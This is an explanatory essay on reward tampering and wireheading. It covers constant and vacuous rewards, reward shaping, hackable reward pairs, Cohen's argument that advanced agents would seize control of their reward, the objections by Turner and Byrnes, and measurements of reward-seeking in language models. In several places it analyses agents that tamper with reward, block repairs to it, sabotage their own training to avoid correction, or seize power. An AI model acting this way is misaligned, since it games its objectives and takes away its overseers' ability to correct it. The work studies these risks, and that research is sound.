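A reward function is *constant* if it gives the same reward in every state, as the one in Aslanides's maze did once the agent had reached the tile. Some constant functions can be exploited, even though they reward nothing in particular. Whether an agent can exploit one depends on whether the function is *vacuous*, which means that every policy open to the agent has the same expected return. Constant functions are often not vacuous, and a function can be vacuous even if it changes from one step to the next.

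### A stuck reward program

Suppose a fault in the cleaning robot's reward program makes it return the same number at every step, whatever the camera shows.

If a robot's reward is always 1 and no reward can be higher than 1, the robot gains nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues allow for this exception, but it holds only if the robot cannot get more than 1 by any means, including changing the program that computes its reward. If the robot could write 100 into its score, the exception would not apply.

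Now suppose the program always outputs 0.5, and a switch in the cellar makes it output 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that never touches the switch has a return of 5, and one that flips it at once has a return of 10. The robot can raise its return only by flipping the switch, because nothing it does to the floor affects the reward.

With a working reward function, an agent may have to give up reward in order to tamper. The robot that earned 0.6 a step for cleaning lost that reward while it prepared a break-in, so tampering wasn't worthwhile if the preparation took too long. The robot stuck at 0.5 gives up nothing, because it earns 0.5 whether it cleans, searches the cellar or stands still. If it reaches the switch after d steps, its return is 5 + 5 × 0.9ᵈ, which is more than 5 however large d is. It doesn't need to know that a switch exists, because even a one per cent chance of finding one makes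 searching better than cleaning, provided that searching is safe. Only risk can deter it. If flipping the switch carries a single chance of shutdown, the robot should flip it as long as that chance is below 50 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the robot that earned 0.6.

So a designer who disabled the reward program to make a robot harmless could leave an ideal reward-maximiser with nothing to do except look for a way to increase its reward. But a robot that learns only from experience receives a reward of 0.5 at every step, so it has no learned reason to go to the cellar until it flips the switch by accident.

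In the notation R(Sₜ; Θₜ) from the previous section, each setting Θ of this program gives a constant function of the state S. The robot's actions also affect Θ, so the reward function can be constant in S and still be exploitable through Θ.

If the robot can't reach the switch, the stuck program is vacuous. Every policy has a return of 5 and is therefore optimal, so we can't predict what the robot will do from the fact that it maximises its return. A robot that cleaned before the fault may keep cleaning out of habit. A planner that compares all its options and finds them equal will follow its programmer's rule for ties, such as taking the first action on the list.

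When the reward is constant, the initial settings of an untrained learner can determine its behaviour. Many learning programs keep an estimate of the return from each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a robot runs such a program in a situation that never changes, with every estimate starting at 0 and the reward stuck at 0.5. If it first tries turning left, its estimate for turning left rises above the others, so it keeps turning left unless it sometimes explores at random. If the reward is stuck at −0.5 instead, the estimate for turning left falls below those for the untried actions, so the robot tries each of them in turn and keeps cycling through them all. Neither constant favours any action over another, but an observer might reasonably conclude that the first robot had been rewarded specifically for turning left.

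### When the agent can end the episode

The stuck robot ran forever, but many tasks come in episodes that the agent can often end by finishing the job, crashing or switching itself off. The agent gets no reward after that, which has the same effect on the total as getting a reward of 0 at every later step.

When an agent can end its own episode, a constant reward affects how long it should keep running. With a reward of +0.1 per step and γ = 0.9, a robot that runs indefinitely gets a return of 1, while one that switches itself off after a single step gets 0.1. With a reward of −0.1 per step, the returns are −1 and −0.1, so the robot does best to stop immediately. Without discounting, the difference grows with every step. Over a thousand steps, the total return is 100 with the positive reward and −100 with the negative one.

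Martin and colleagues proved this reversal, from avoiding death to seeking it, for ideal agents. Their proofs assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value is not 0. This excludes a constant reward of exactly 0, the only constant that is vacuous for an agent that can end its own episode, because living and dying then have equal value. Martin and colleagues set such cases aside because the agent has no interesting decision to make.

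They suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to specify in advance what counts as dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. An agent that can't reach its own off switch can also provoke its owner into using it, and the quickest way to do that may be to cause some damage.

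The same effect appears in trained agents. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to get a high score in some Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle, so an agent that stays alive has to keep returning the ball, and the ball breaks bricks. The constant reward contains no information about bricks, but it leads the agent to break them because of how the game defines death. With a negative constant, the agent tries to end the game as fast as it can. To test curiosity without this help, the researchers removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so the agent had reason to avoid death only if it was boring.

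Designers can also build in the bias without noticing. In one kind of imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative. In their example, the expert moves through three states in a row, and the third is the goal. Under the positive formula, the first move earns about 0.30, the second about 0.48, and a move back from the second state to the first almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert returns 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing gets 1.06, so it does better by delaying the end than by imitating the expert perfectly.

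*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both biases in small grid tasks. Agents given only positive rewards learned none of the tasks, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In tasks with several possible endings, they gave shorter episodes but fewer successes, since any ending stopped the penalty the agent received on every step.

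*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, uses constant rewards to test whether an algorithm is biased towards ending episodes early or prolonging them. In two of its tasks, the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping early does well when the rewards are −1 and poorly when they are +1, and one with the opposite bias does the reverse.

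Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by letting the system learn a reward for the state after the end, instead of leaving it at 0. If the robot gets a constant +0.1 a step and γ is 0.9, the reward for its final step must be 1, which is the usual 0.1 plus 0.9 for the later steps it will miss. Its return is then 1 no matter when it stops, so the repaired function is vacuous, although it is no longer constant.

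### Rewards that cancel out

A reward function can vary much more than that and still be vacuous. The cleaning robot's amended program gave a point for every patch of dirt that disappeared and deducted one for every patch that appeared. Without discounting, the sum of these rewards *telescopes*, meaning that the middle terms cancel and leave the number of patches in view at the start minus the number at the end. The robot therefore gains nothing by spilling dirt and sweeping it up again.

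With discounting, a point lost now and regained a step later no longer cancel exactly, which is why the amended program still gave different returns for different policies. A small change restores the cancellation. Give every state s a number Φ(s) (phi), called its *potential*. For the robot, let the potential be minus the number of patches in view, so that it rises as the floor gets cleaner. For a move from state s to state s′, pay

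F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Written out and discounted, the rewards for the first three steps are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the first term goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence the state it starts in.

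The robot starts with three patches in view, so its return should be 3 whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, this is how four policies get there:

| What the robot does | Reward at each step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans three patches and stops | 1.2, 1.1, 1, then 0 for ever | 3 |
| Stands still | 0.3 for ever | 3 |
| Cleans, then spills and sweeps for ever | 1.2, 1.1, 1, then −0.9, 1, −0.9, 1, … | 3 |
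| Covers the camera at the first step | 3, then 0 for ever | 3 |

Covering the camera with the cloth no longer has an advantage, but neither does cleaning. The table also shows that under a reward of this form, single steps around a circle can earn reward, as sweeping up spilled dirt does, but no policy can raise its return by going around. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point to correct the claim, sometimes made, that going around in a circle earns nothing.

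Telescoping can also cap a reward without making it vacuous. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) rewards an agent for decreases in its simulated needs and proves that no policy can collect more than 0.75 from this reward, even by resetting the needs directly.

A reward that makes no difference to an ideal agent is useful as an addition to one that does. An agent rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before it first reaches it. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress, a practice called *shaping*, but these can encourage unintended behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that they rewarded for driving towards a goal but did not punish for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

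Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of the problem without discounting. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent that keeps going back and forth gains 1 point per round trip and eventually collects more than it would get for reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead a difference in potential, the step back also loses the 3 bonus points gained by the step forward, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it would without a bonus.

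Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a difference in potential, discounted as above, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any MDP. Conversely, they proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the original reward by a positive number, can make the agent's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore preserves the full ranking of policies.

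If an episode can end, the cancellation also requires every end state to have a potential of 0. The repaired constant from earlier comes from a potential of 0 in the end states and −1 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, each step before the last adds a reward of −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, and the last step adds 0 + 1 = 1. These are the rewards that made the robot indifferent to when it stopped.

These guarantees concern the return over a whole episode, but a learner may respond to only a small part of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids where a wall or a strip of lava, with a single opening, separated the start from the goal. Stepping into lava ended the episode. One group of agents got a bonus for every step that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. None of the 20 runs learned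 the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every episode. When the researchers used the same distance as a potential, only three of 20 runs failed to learn.

As with the robot that learned to spin, a reward that favoured nothing overall still affected the agent while it was learning, which the theorem does not cover. The potential in these experiments was negative everywhere except at the two kinds of ending, goal and lava, where it had to be 0, so stepping into lava brought an immediate reward. Halfway to the goal, that step gave a reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over the whole episode, the shaping rewards came to the same total for death as for success, so they would not have led an ideal agent into the lava. But early in training, between 53 and 58 per cent of episodes ended in lava, depending on how far the agent could see, compared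 with 19 to 23 per cent without shaping.

### Hackable pairs

A shaped reward function and the original are safe to exchange because they rank all policies in the same order. Designers usually hope for something looser, namely a rough substitute for the intended reward, or *proxy*, that never leads the agent to do worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how much looser it can be. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

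J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is *unhackable* if no change from one policy in the set to another raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other.

A constant reward function in an endless task forms an unhackable pair with every other function, since no change of policy raises or lowers its return. The same is true of any vacuous function, which Skalse and colleagues call "trivial". Unhackability is therefore a weak guarantee, since a robot with a vacuous reward function might leave every room in the house dirty and still count as safe from reward hacking. The definition also has to cover everything the agent can affect. If the state of the house includes the switch in the cellar, the program stuck at 0.5 isn't constant, because it gives a reward of 1 in every state where the switch is on.

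Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about the three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], one point for each clean room. A designer leaves out the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0].

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is safe as long as the robot's policy is deterministic, so that it either cleans a given room or doesn't. Any two such policies with different proxy returns differ by at least one point on the proxy. The kitchen is worth only one point of true reward, so neglecting it can cancel a gain on the proxy but never outweigh it. If the designer leaves out the bedroom as well, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0] and is no longer safe. Cleaning only the attic then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but less true reward (1 versus 2).

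A proxy that ignores differences in reward between rooms can go wrong in the same way. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point for each room is safe for deterministic policies. If the kitchen's true reward is 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, even though their true reward is only 2.5.

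Even [1, 1, 0] fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its expected return is 0.9 under the proxy reward and 1.9 under the true reward, which reflects what its owner wants. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises to 1 while its true return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. A pair of reward functions is unhackable over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if one of them is vacuous or the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

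The argument is simplest when the agent can toss a coin at the start and remember how it landed. Suppose that neither function is vacuous and the pair is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both functions, and some policy is worst under both. The agent can get any return in between by mixing these two, following the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Under each function, any other policy therefore earns the same as some mixture. Suppose that the two functions match a policy to different mixtures, for example one with a 30 per cent chance of the best policy under the first function and one with a 70 per cent chance under the second. A half-and-half mixture then does better than that policy under the first function and worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every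 policy, so the functions put all policies in the same order.

Agents that choose by the current state alone can't always mix two policies by picking one at random and following it throughout. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once and then walks left or right will reach one end. An agent with no memory has to toss the coin again at every step, so it wanders back and forth in the middle. For these agents, Skalse and colleagues use the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction, it can also shift its visit counts slightly in every direction the environment allows. Unless the returns under the two reward functions rise and fall together, some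 small shift will raise one and lower the other.

The result requires only a small region of policies in which every slight adjustment is possible, so it still holds when we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

If a finite set of policies contains at least two with different visit counts, then any true reward forms an unhackable pair with some proxy that is neither vacuous nor equivalent to it. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies form such a set. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that would be hackable and stops just before the pair becomes hackable. In the three-room house, we could start from [1, 1, 1] and lower the reward for cleaning the kitchen. Below 0, the robot would earn more on the proxy by leaving the kitchen dirty, which lowers the true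 return. At exactly 0, the kitchen makes no difference to the proxy, and the pair is still unhackable for deterministic policies. Random mixing removes this stopping point because it fills in the gaps between the returns.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the repaired and true reward functions are unhackable on a finite set of just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy. This guarantee is modest, but designers often need to compare exactly these two, the policy they already have and the one that full optimisation would produce.

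Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike. For example, a dishwashing robot may have a possible policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. Switching from that policy to one that cleans the dishes would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, so the two reward functions count as hackable, even though no dishwashing robot will start from that policy. They are more worried about simple policies with high true return but low proxy return. An agent might pass through these early in training and earn its designer's trust, then get worse as it kept optimising the proxy.

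Optimising the proxy in a hackable pair may also do little harm. If the three-room robot maximises the proxy [1, 1, 0], it will always clean the attic and the bedroom, and its true return will be 2 or 3, depending on whether it cleans the kitchen. The theorem shows that some change of policy would be harmful, but not how harmful it would be or how likely training is to produce it. So I think Skalse and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The theorem supports the claim that they are hackable, but whether they can be safely optimised depends on how much the proxy and true reward disagree and on which policy training produces.

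### After the function is rewritten

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to write its own update and uses it to replace its reward function with a constant one that always gives the maximum reward. From then on, its reward carries no information about what it should do.

Some wireheads have a continuing incentive to tamper with their reward. A robot that has to write 100 into its score at every step gets less reward on any step when it doesn't. Likewise, the rat in the Skinner box soon stopped pressing the lever once pressing no longer delivered current. But an agent that has permanently rewritten its reward function to return the maximum gets that reward whether or not it tampers again, so it gains no reward by repeating the act.

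An agent that plans ahead may still have a reason to protect its reward function. The function gives the maximum in every state today, but the manufacturer could send another update tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, the agent's return is 10 if the constant stays and 6 if an immediate repair means it earns 0.6 a step for honest work. It therefore has a reason to block the repair, much as the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid had a reason to walk round the user. Everitt and colleagues' exception for functions already at the maximum therefore needs qualifying. An agent with such a function has no reason to change it, but may have a strong reason to stop anyone else from changing it, which is also reward tampering. This incentive disappears only when nobody can repair the function or switch the agent off, in which case every policy has a return of 10.

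A learner that doesn't plan has no such reason to guard anything. Many learners adjust their behaviour according to the difference between what they expected and what they got. Suppose the robot was getting a reward of 0.6 a step and expected a return of 6. On the first step after the rewrite, it gets 1 and still expects 6 from there on, so the difference is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = 0.4. Because the difference is positive, the learning program strengthens whatever the robot just did, even if it only bumped into a chair. The expected return then climbs towards 10, where the difference is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 and the program neither strengthens nor weakens anything.

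The robot then acts from habit, including whatever it happened to be doing while its expectations caught up. Its habits can preserve the tampering for a long time if nobody intervenes, but the robot won't defend it. If it drifts into leaving its update channel open, its reward won't fall until the manufacturer has already used the channel to restore the original function. This kind of wirehead should be fairly easy to repair, though one that plans to keep its reward may not be.

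## Whether an agent trained by reward comes to seek reward

The calculations of when tampering benefits the agent all assumed that it chooses its actions to get reward. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such an agent.

Reward can play two parts in a machine. It can be a *goal*, as it is for an ideal reward-maximiser such as AIXI. Or it can be a *training signal*, a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, the program changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

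Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s, G is the return that followed, and α is a small step size. ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. Reward enters only through the multiplier G, which sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces the robot's action. The policy need not receive the reward as an input, so the designer can delete the reward program after training and the robot will keep sweeping.

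A policy trained in this way could still end up with reward as its goal, because its parameters might encode a planner that works out what earns reward and does it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is.

### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its own reward. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Since the box is always right, the designer has chosen the right thing to measure.

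The agent has to learn from experience where its reward comes from, and two hypotheses fit everything it has observed. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera records. The two models make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

To find out which model is right, the agent can hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera lens. If the paper shows 1 while the box shows 0.6, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent gets 1 and drops the distal model. The test can't come out the other way, because reward reaches the agent only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that an agent that takes a large reward as a message about the world may conclude that we were pleased by the reward being sent, and "no observation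 can refute that".

Cohen's argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and will pay for information that is worth having.
3. The distal model does not start out far more plausible to it than the proximal one.
4. Testing between the two costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would probably give it secure control of its reward, even against human resistance.
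6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents at any game it can win.

Given premises 1 to 4, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal model. Adding premises 5 and 6 leads to the conclusion that the agent would seize power, since people would soon switch off an agent that only taped a sheet of paper with a number on it to its lens. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

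Cohen gives cases where the premises fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler model than any that includes the planet Earth and a computer on it, so premise 3 is false. Premise 4 fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because it can't give one up to run an experiment. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates premise 2.

Critics mostly dispute premise 3 and the unnumbered assumption that the agent wants to maximise whatever its reward turns out to be. Premise 3 is easy to quantify. Holding up the paper is the same kind of gamble as trying the delusion box once. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work, that gamble was worthwhile at only about a 1.5 per cent chance of success. A patient agent therefore needs a very strong prior belief in the distal model to leave the camera alone.

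A designer might try to supply that belief by holding up sheets of paper during training and pressing a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the proximal model can accommodate this by equating reward with the number the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. This version is more complicated than the original, and Cohen thinks it worth investigating whether enough such complications would make an agent ignore the proximal model.

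### What a reward strengthens

The best-known objection is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When the cleaning robot first sweeps up a patch of dirt, those computations concern dirt, the brush and the way round the sofa, so the training algorithm strengthens them. It doesn't strengthen computations about how to increase a number in the robot's memory, because the robot wasn't doing any.

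After many such updates, the robot has habits for dealing with dirt and, if it can plan, perhaps plans for getting a clean floor. Suppose it then learns that a cell in its memory holds its score. It can work out that writing 100 there would make the learning algorithm reinforce the habit of writing to memory. But that habit wouldn't help a robot that aims for clean floors, so the robot has no reason to seek the reward, even though it knows how to get it.

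Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with an explicit model of the world. Turner allowed that if an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training would strengthen those thoughts, but argued that nothing guarantees they will arise in the first place.

The limits of exploration support Turner here, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the robot has done. If getting into the memory takes eight keystrokes in the right order, and a robot pressing keys at random has a one in ten chance of hitting each, a random attempt succeeds once in 100 million. A training run with a million attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a success. Theorems that guarantee that a learner finds the best policy typically assume that it keeps trying every action in every state, but a real robot would wreck itself long before it had done so.

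This protection weakens as the exploit becomes easier to find, though. A language model that grades its own answers can tamper in one step, so ordinary variation in its output will produce the exploit almost immediately. A single success can also do a lot of damage, because the update rule multiplies each change by the return. Writing 100 into its score brought the robot about 300 times the return of cleaning the floor, so the update is also about 300 times larger, unless the algorithm caps it, as many do.

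Cohen describes a way for training to bypass the exploration barrier. Some algorithms train the policy partly on imagined experience generated from a learned model of the world. Cohen raises this in response to a point Turner also makes, that evolution selected people for leaving offspring without making that their main concern. Natural selection acts on a heuristic only when real organisms use it, so people have had no time to adapt to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a decent world model could have tested policies in an imagined world with sperm banks before any existed.

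The same technique could train a robot to tamper before it has ever done so. If the learned model predicts that reward equals the number in the memory cell, then imagined break-ins earn imagined reward, and the algorithm reinforces them. They earn nothing if the model instead predicts that reward comes from clean floors. So premise 3 matters even for a policy that doesn't represent where reward comes from, because the program that trains it may.

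### Plans judged by present desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes reaches a conclusion close to Turner's, but about learners that do plan with a model of the world. Such a learner predicts the outcomes of its plans and scores them with a *value function*, its learned estimate of future reward. It can't check hypothetical cases against the real reward function because it only observes the rewards it receives.

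Byrnes pictures this as an agent with desires and a demon that edits them without understanding them or the world. The agent carries out whichever plan it finds most desirable. When a reward doesn't match the desirability of what happened, the demon adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent had in mind at the time. Together they tend towards higher reward, but the agent pursues whatever the demon has made desirable so far, which may or may not include reward itself.

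Whether an agent trained by reward comes to seek reward depends on which of its concepts get credit for the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot scores an outcome by adding two weights, one for "dirt gone" and one for each point added to "the number in my memory". After every reward of 1, training adjusts the weights of whichever concepts the robot had in mind to close the gap between the total and the reward. If the robot knows only about dirt at first, the weight for dirt climbs to 1. When the robot later discovers the number, its predictions are already correct, so the weight for the number stays at 0. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If the robot has both concepts from the start and they are equally prominent, each weight ends up at 0.5.

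Byrnes also expects timing to matter. If credit goes mainly to events just before the reward, the sight of the dirt vanishing is more likely to receive it than the reward itself. Credit assignment may also favour simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas.

Byrnes thinks the most natural outcome is a *weak* wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal. A *strong* drive would be a desire for reward and nothing else. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has the weak one and hardly anyone the strong one. But even a weak drive can lead the robot to tamper with its reward. If cleaning and the reward number in memory each have a weight of 0.5, cleaning a patch scores 1, writing 1 into memory without cleaning scores 0.5, and writing 100 scores 50. Unless the robot's desires level off as the number grows, a weight of 0.5 on reward is enough to make it prefer tampering to cleaning.

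Tomasik (2014) argues that simple learners don't wirehead deliberately because they don't know how. Agents with a detailed model of the world may see how to do it, but they can also see that it would stop them from achieving what they now want. According to Tomasik, an agent can give itself a perfect score by rewriting its utility function only if it judges actions by the function it will have afterwards. If it instead judges by its present function, values clean patches and expects to clean a thousand more, it will count a rewrite that makes it stop cleaning as a loss of a thousand patches, however satisfied it would be afterwards.

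This dilemma leaves out agents that are clever enough to find the exploit but not to foresee what it will do to their goals. Tomasik allows for accidents of this kind, and for simpler ones such as a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a bulb forever. The second half of the dilemma also assumes that the agent's present goals concern the world. If its present goal is the reward number itself, the exploit doesn't conflict with that goal. The argument explains how an agent that already has other goals could resist wireheading, but it can't show that training will give an agent such goals.

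Foresight can also lead an agent to tamper with its reward machinery. A robot that cares about clean floors and understands its own training can see that training might someday edit that desire. Byrnes therefore expects the planning part of the robot to sabotage the training process by default, unless it has come to like and endorse being edited. So an agent with no interest in reward may still seize its reward program to stop the updates. This isn't reward hacking, because the agent isn't seeking a high score, but the owner still loses the ability to correct it.

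### Declining heroin

Someone who has never taken heroin may believe that it is intensely pleasant and still turn it down. That person has a model of the world, a reward system and full knowledge of a way to exploit it, which raises the question of what in them leads them to refuse.

A person might refuse an addictive drug out of patience. Addiction brings years of misery, and a far-sighted maximiser of pleasure would refuse for that reason alone. If that is the reason, the refusal is no evidence against reward-seeking. Tomasik removes this explanation by adapting a thought experiment of the philosopher Robert Nozick, imagining a machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy, with no withdrawal or later misery. A mother who still refuses because her children would in fact have no one to look after them is judging the offer by a desire about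 her children, since her feelings about them would be better in the machine.

Fear, whether from upbringing or evolution, may also help a person refuse heroin, and it doesn't require any planning. But in the clearest cases, the person predicts what taking it would lead to and refuses because of the desires they have when it is offered. This only works before they start using heroin, because the drug changes those desires. The same person, knowing the same facts, may choose differently after a month of use.

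A robot has this protection only if it has come to want things in the world before it gets access to its reward, and can predict how access would change those wants. Turner suggests keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. The robot also needs control over its exploration. Many learning programs make an agent occasionally take a random action, whatever it prefers. For the person in the example, that would be like getting an occasional injection whether or not they agreed to it.

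### Habits that spread, and runs that win

Cohen's main reply to Turner is that a generally useful agent can't rely on fixed habits. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it must use the first rounds of each game to work out its goal, which means treating something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about that goal. Cohen is willing to make the argument without the word "reward". The agent learns its goal from an observation, observations have physical causes, and the agent can interfere with those causes. When critics object that a chess program "just wants to win at chess", Cohen thinks they are describing an agent with an enormous bias towards the distal model. On this reading, Turner is in effect denying premise 3.

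The translation is fair for an agent that is still trying to learn its goal, but it fits less well for one that has stopped trying. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the well-known case of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. Cohen regards this kind of mistake as a limit on how advanced the agent can be, because an open-minded agent that could still see its reward would soon correct it. But many systems stop receiving reward when their training ends, so nothing corrects such mistakes after that.

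The games do suggest how a general habit could arise. If a robot trains equally on a hundred kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them gets reinforced in 1 per cent of episodes. The habit of working out how a task is scored, and then doing what scores well, can help in every episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this breadth as one reason training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere, but stresses that this outcome is far from certain. The habit of doing what the instructions ask is just as general, and it earns just as much reward as long as the scoring matches the instructions. Training can favour one habit over the other only on tasks where the scoring and the instructions differ.

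The same goes for selection among training runs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that the rival predictions that AIs will pursue reward, follow a patchwork of habits, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal are justified in the same way, since each motivation can produce behaviour that training rewards highly. Suppose a developer carries out a thousand runs and keeps the one with the highest score, and exactly one run has produced a reward-seeker. If all thousand score the same, the reward-seeker has a one in a thousand chance of being kept. If the tasks include a flaw that only the reward-seeker exploits to score higher, it is always kept. Adding more runs makes it more likely that at least one produces a reward-seeker, but selection favours that run only if it scores higher than the others.

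Developers can remove that advantage by fixing flaws, but Redwood Research warns that selecting against reward-seekers could leave systems that are harder to spot. Some might aim to stay deployed, and give up reward when that helps them survive the selection. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives. That is a large omission here, because Byrnes and Tomasik rely on reflection to keep an agent from wireheading.

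### Language models and their graders

Unlike Turner's robot, which had no concept of reward when its training began, a language model has read about reward models and AI evaluations before it receives its first reward. *Demand characteristics* compares it to a volunteer in a psychology experiment who guesses what the experimenter hopes to find. If reasoning about what its trainers are rewarding leads to higher reward, training will reinforce that reasoning. This matches the case in the two-weight example where both ideas are present from the start and share the credit. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than the 2022 essay allowed, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

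Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure part of this. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards. When users want the same thing the grader rewards, a model that follows the users behaves just like one that follows the grader. Telling a model in the prompt that the two differ doesn't reliably separate these cases, because the model may recognise a test. One model did what the users wanted because it expected the graders to reward that.

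The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of memos, articles and style guides written about an invented world. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks, and the difference between them showed whose preference had more influence. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and follow the preference to please them.

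The team checked the method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then tested several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew as training went on, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little.

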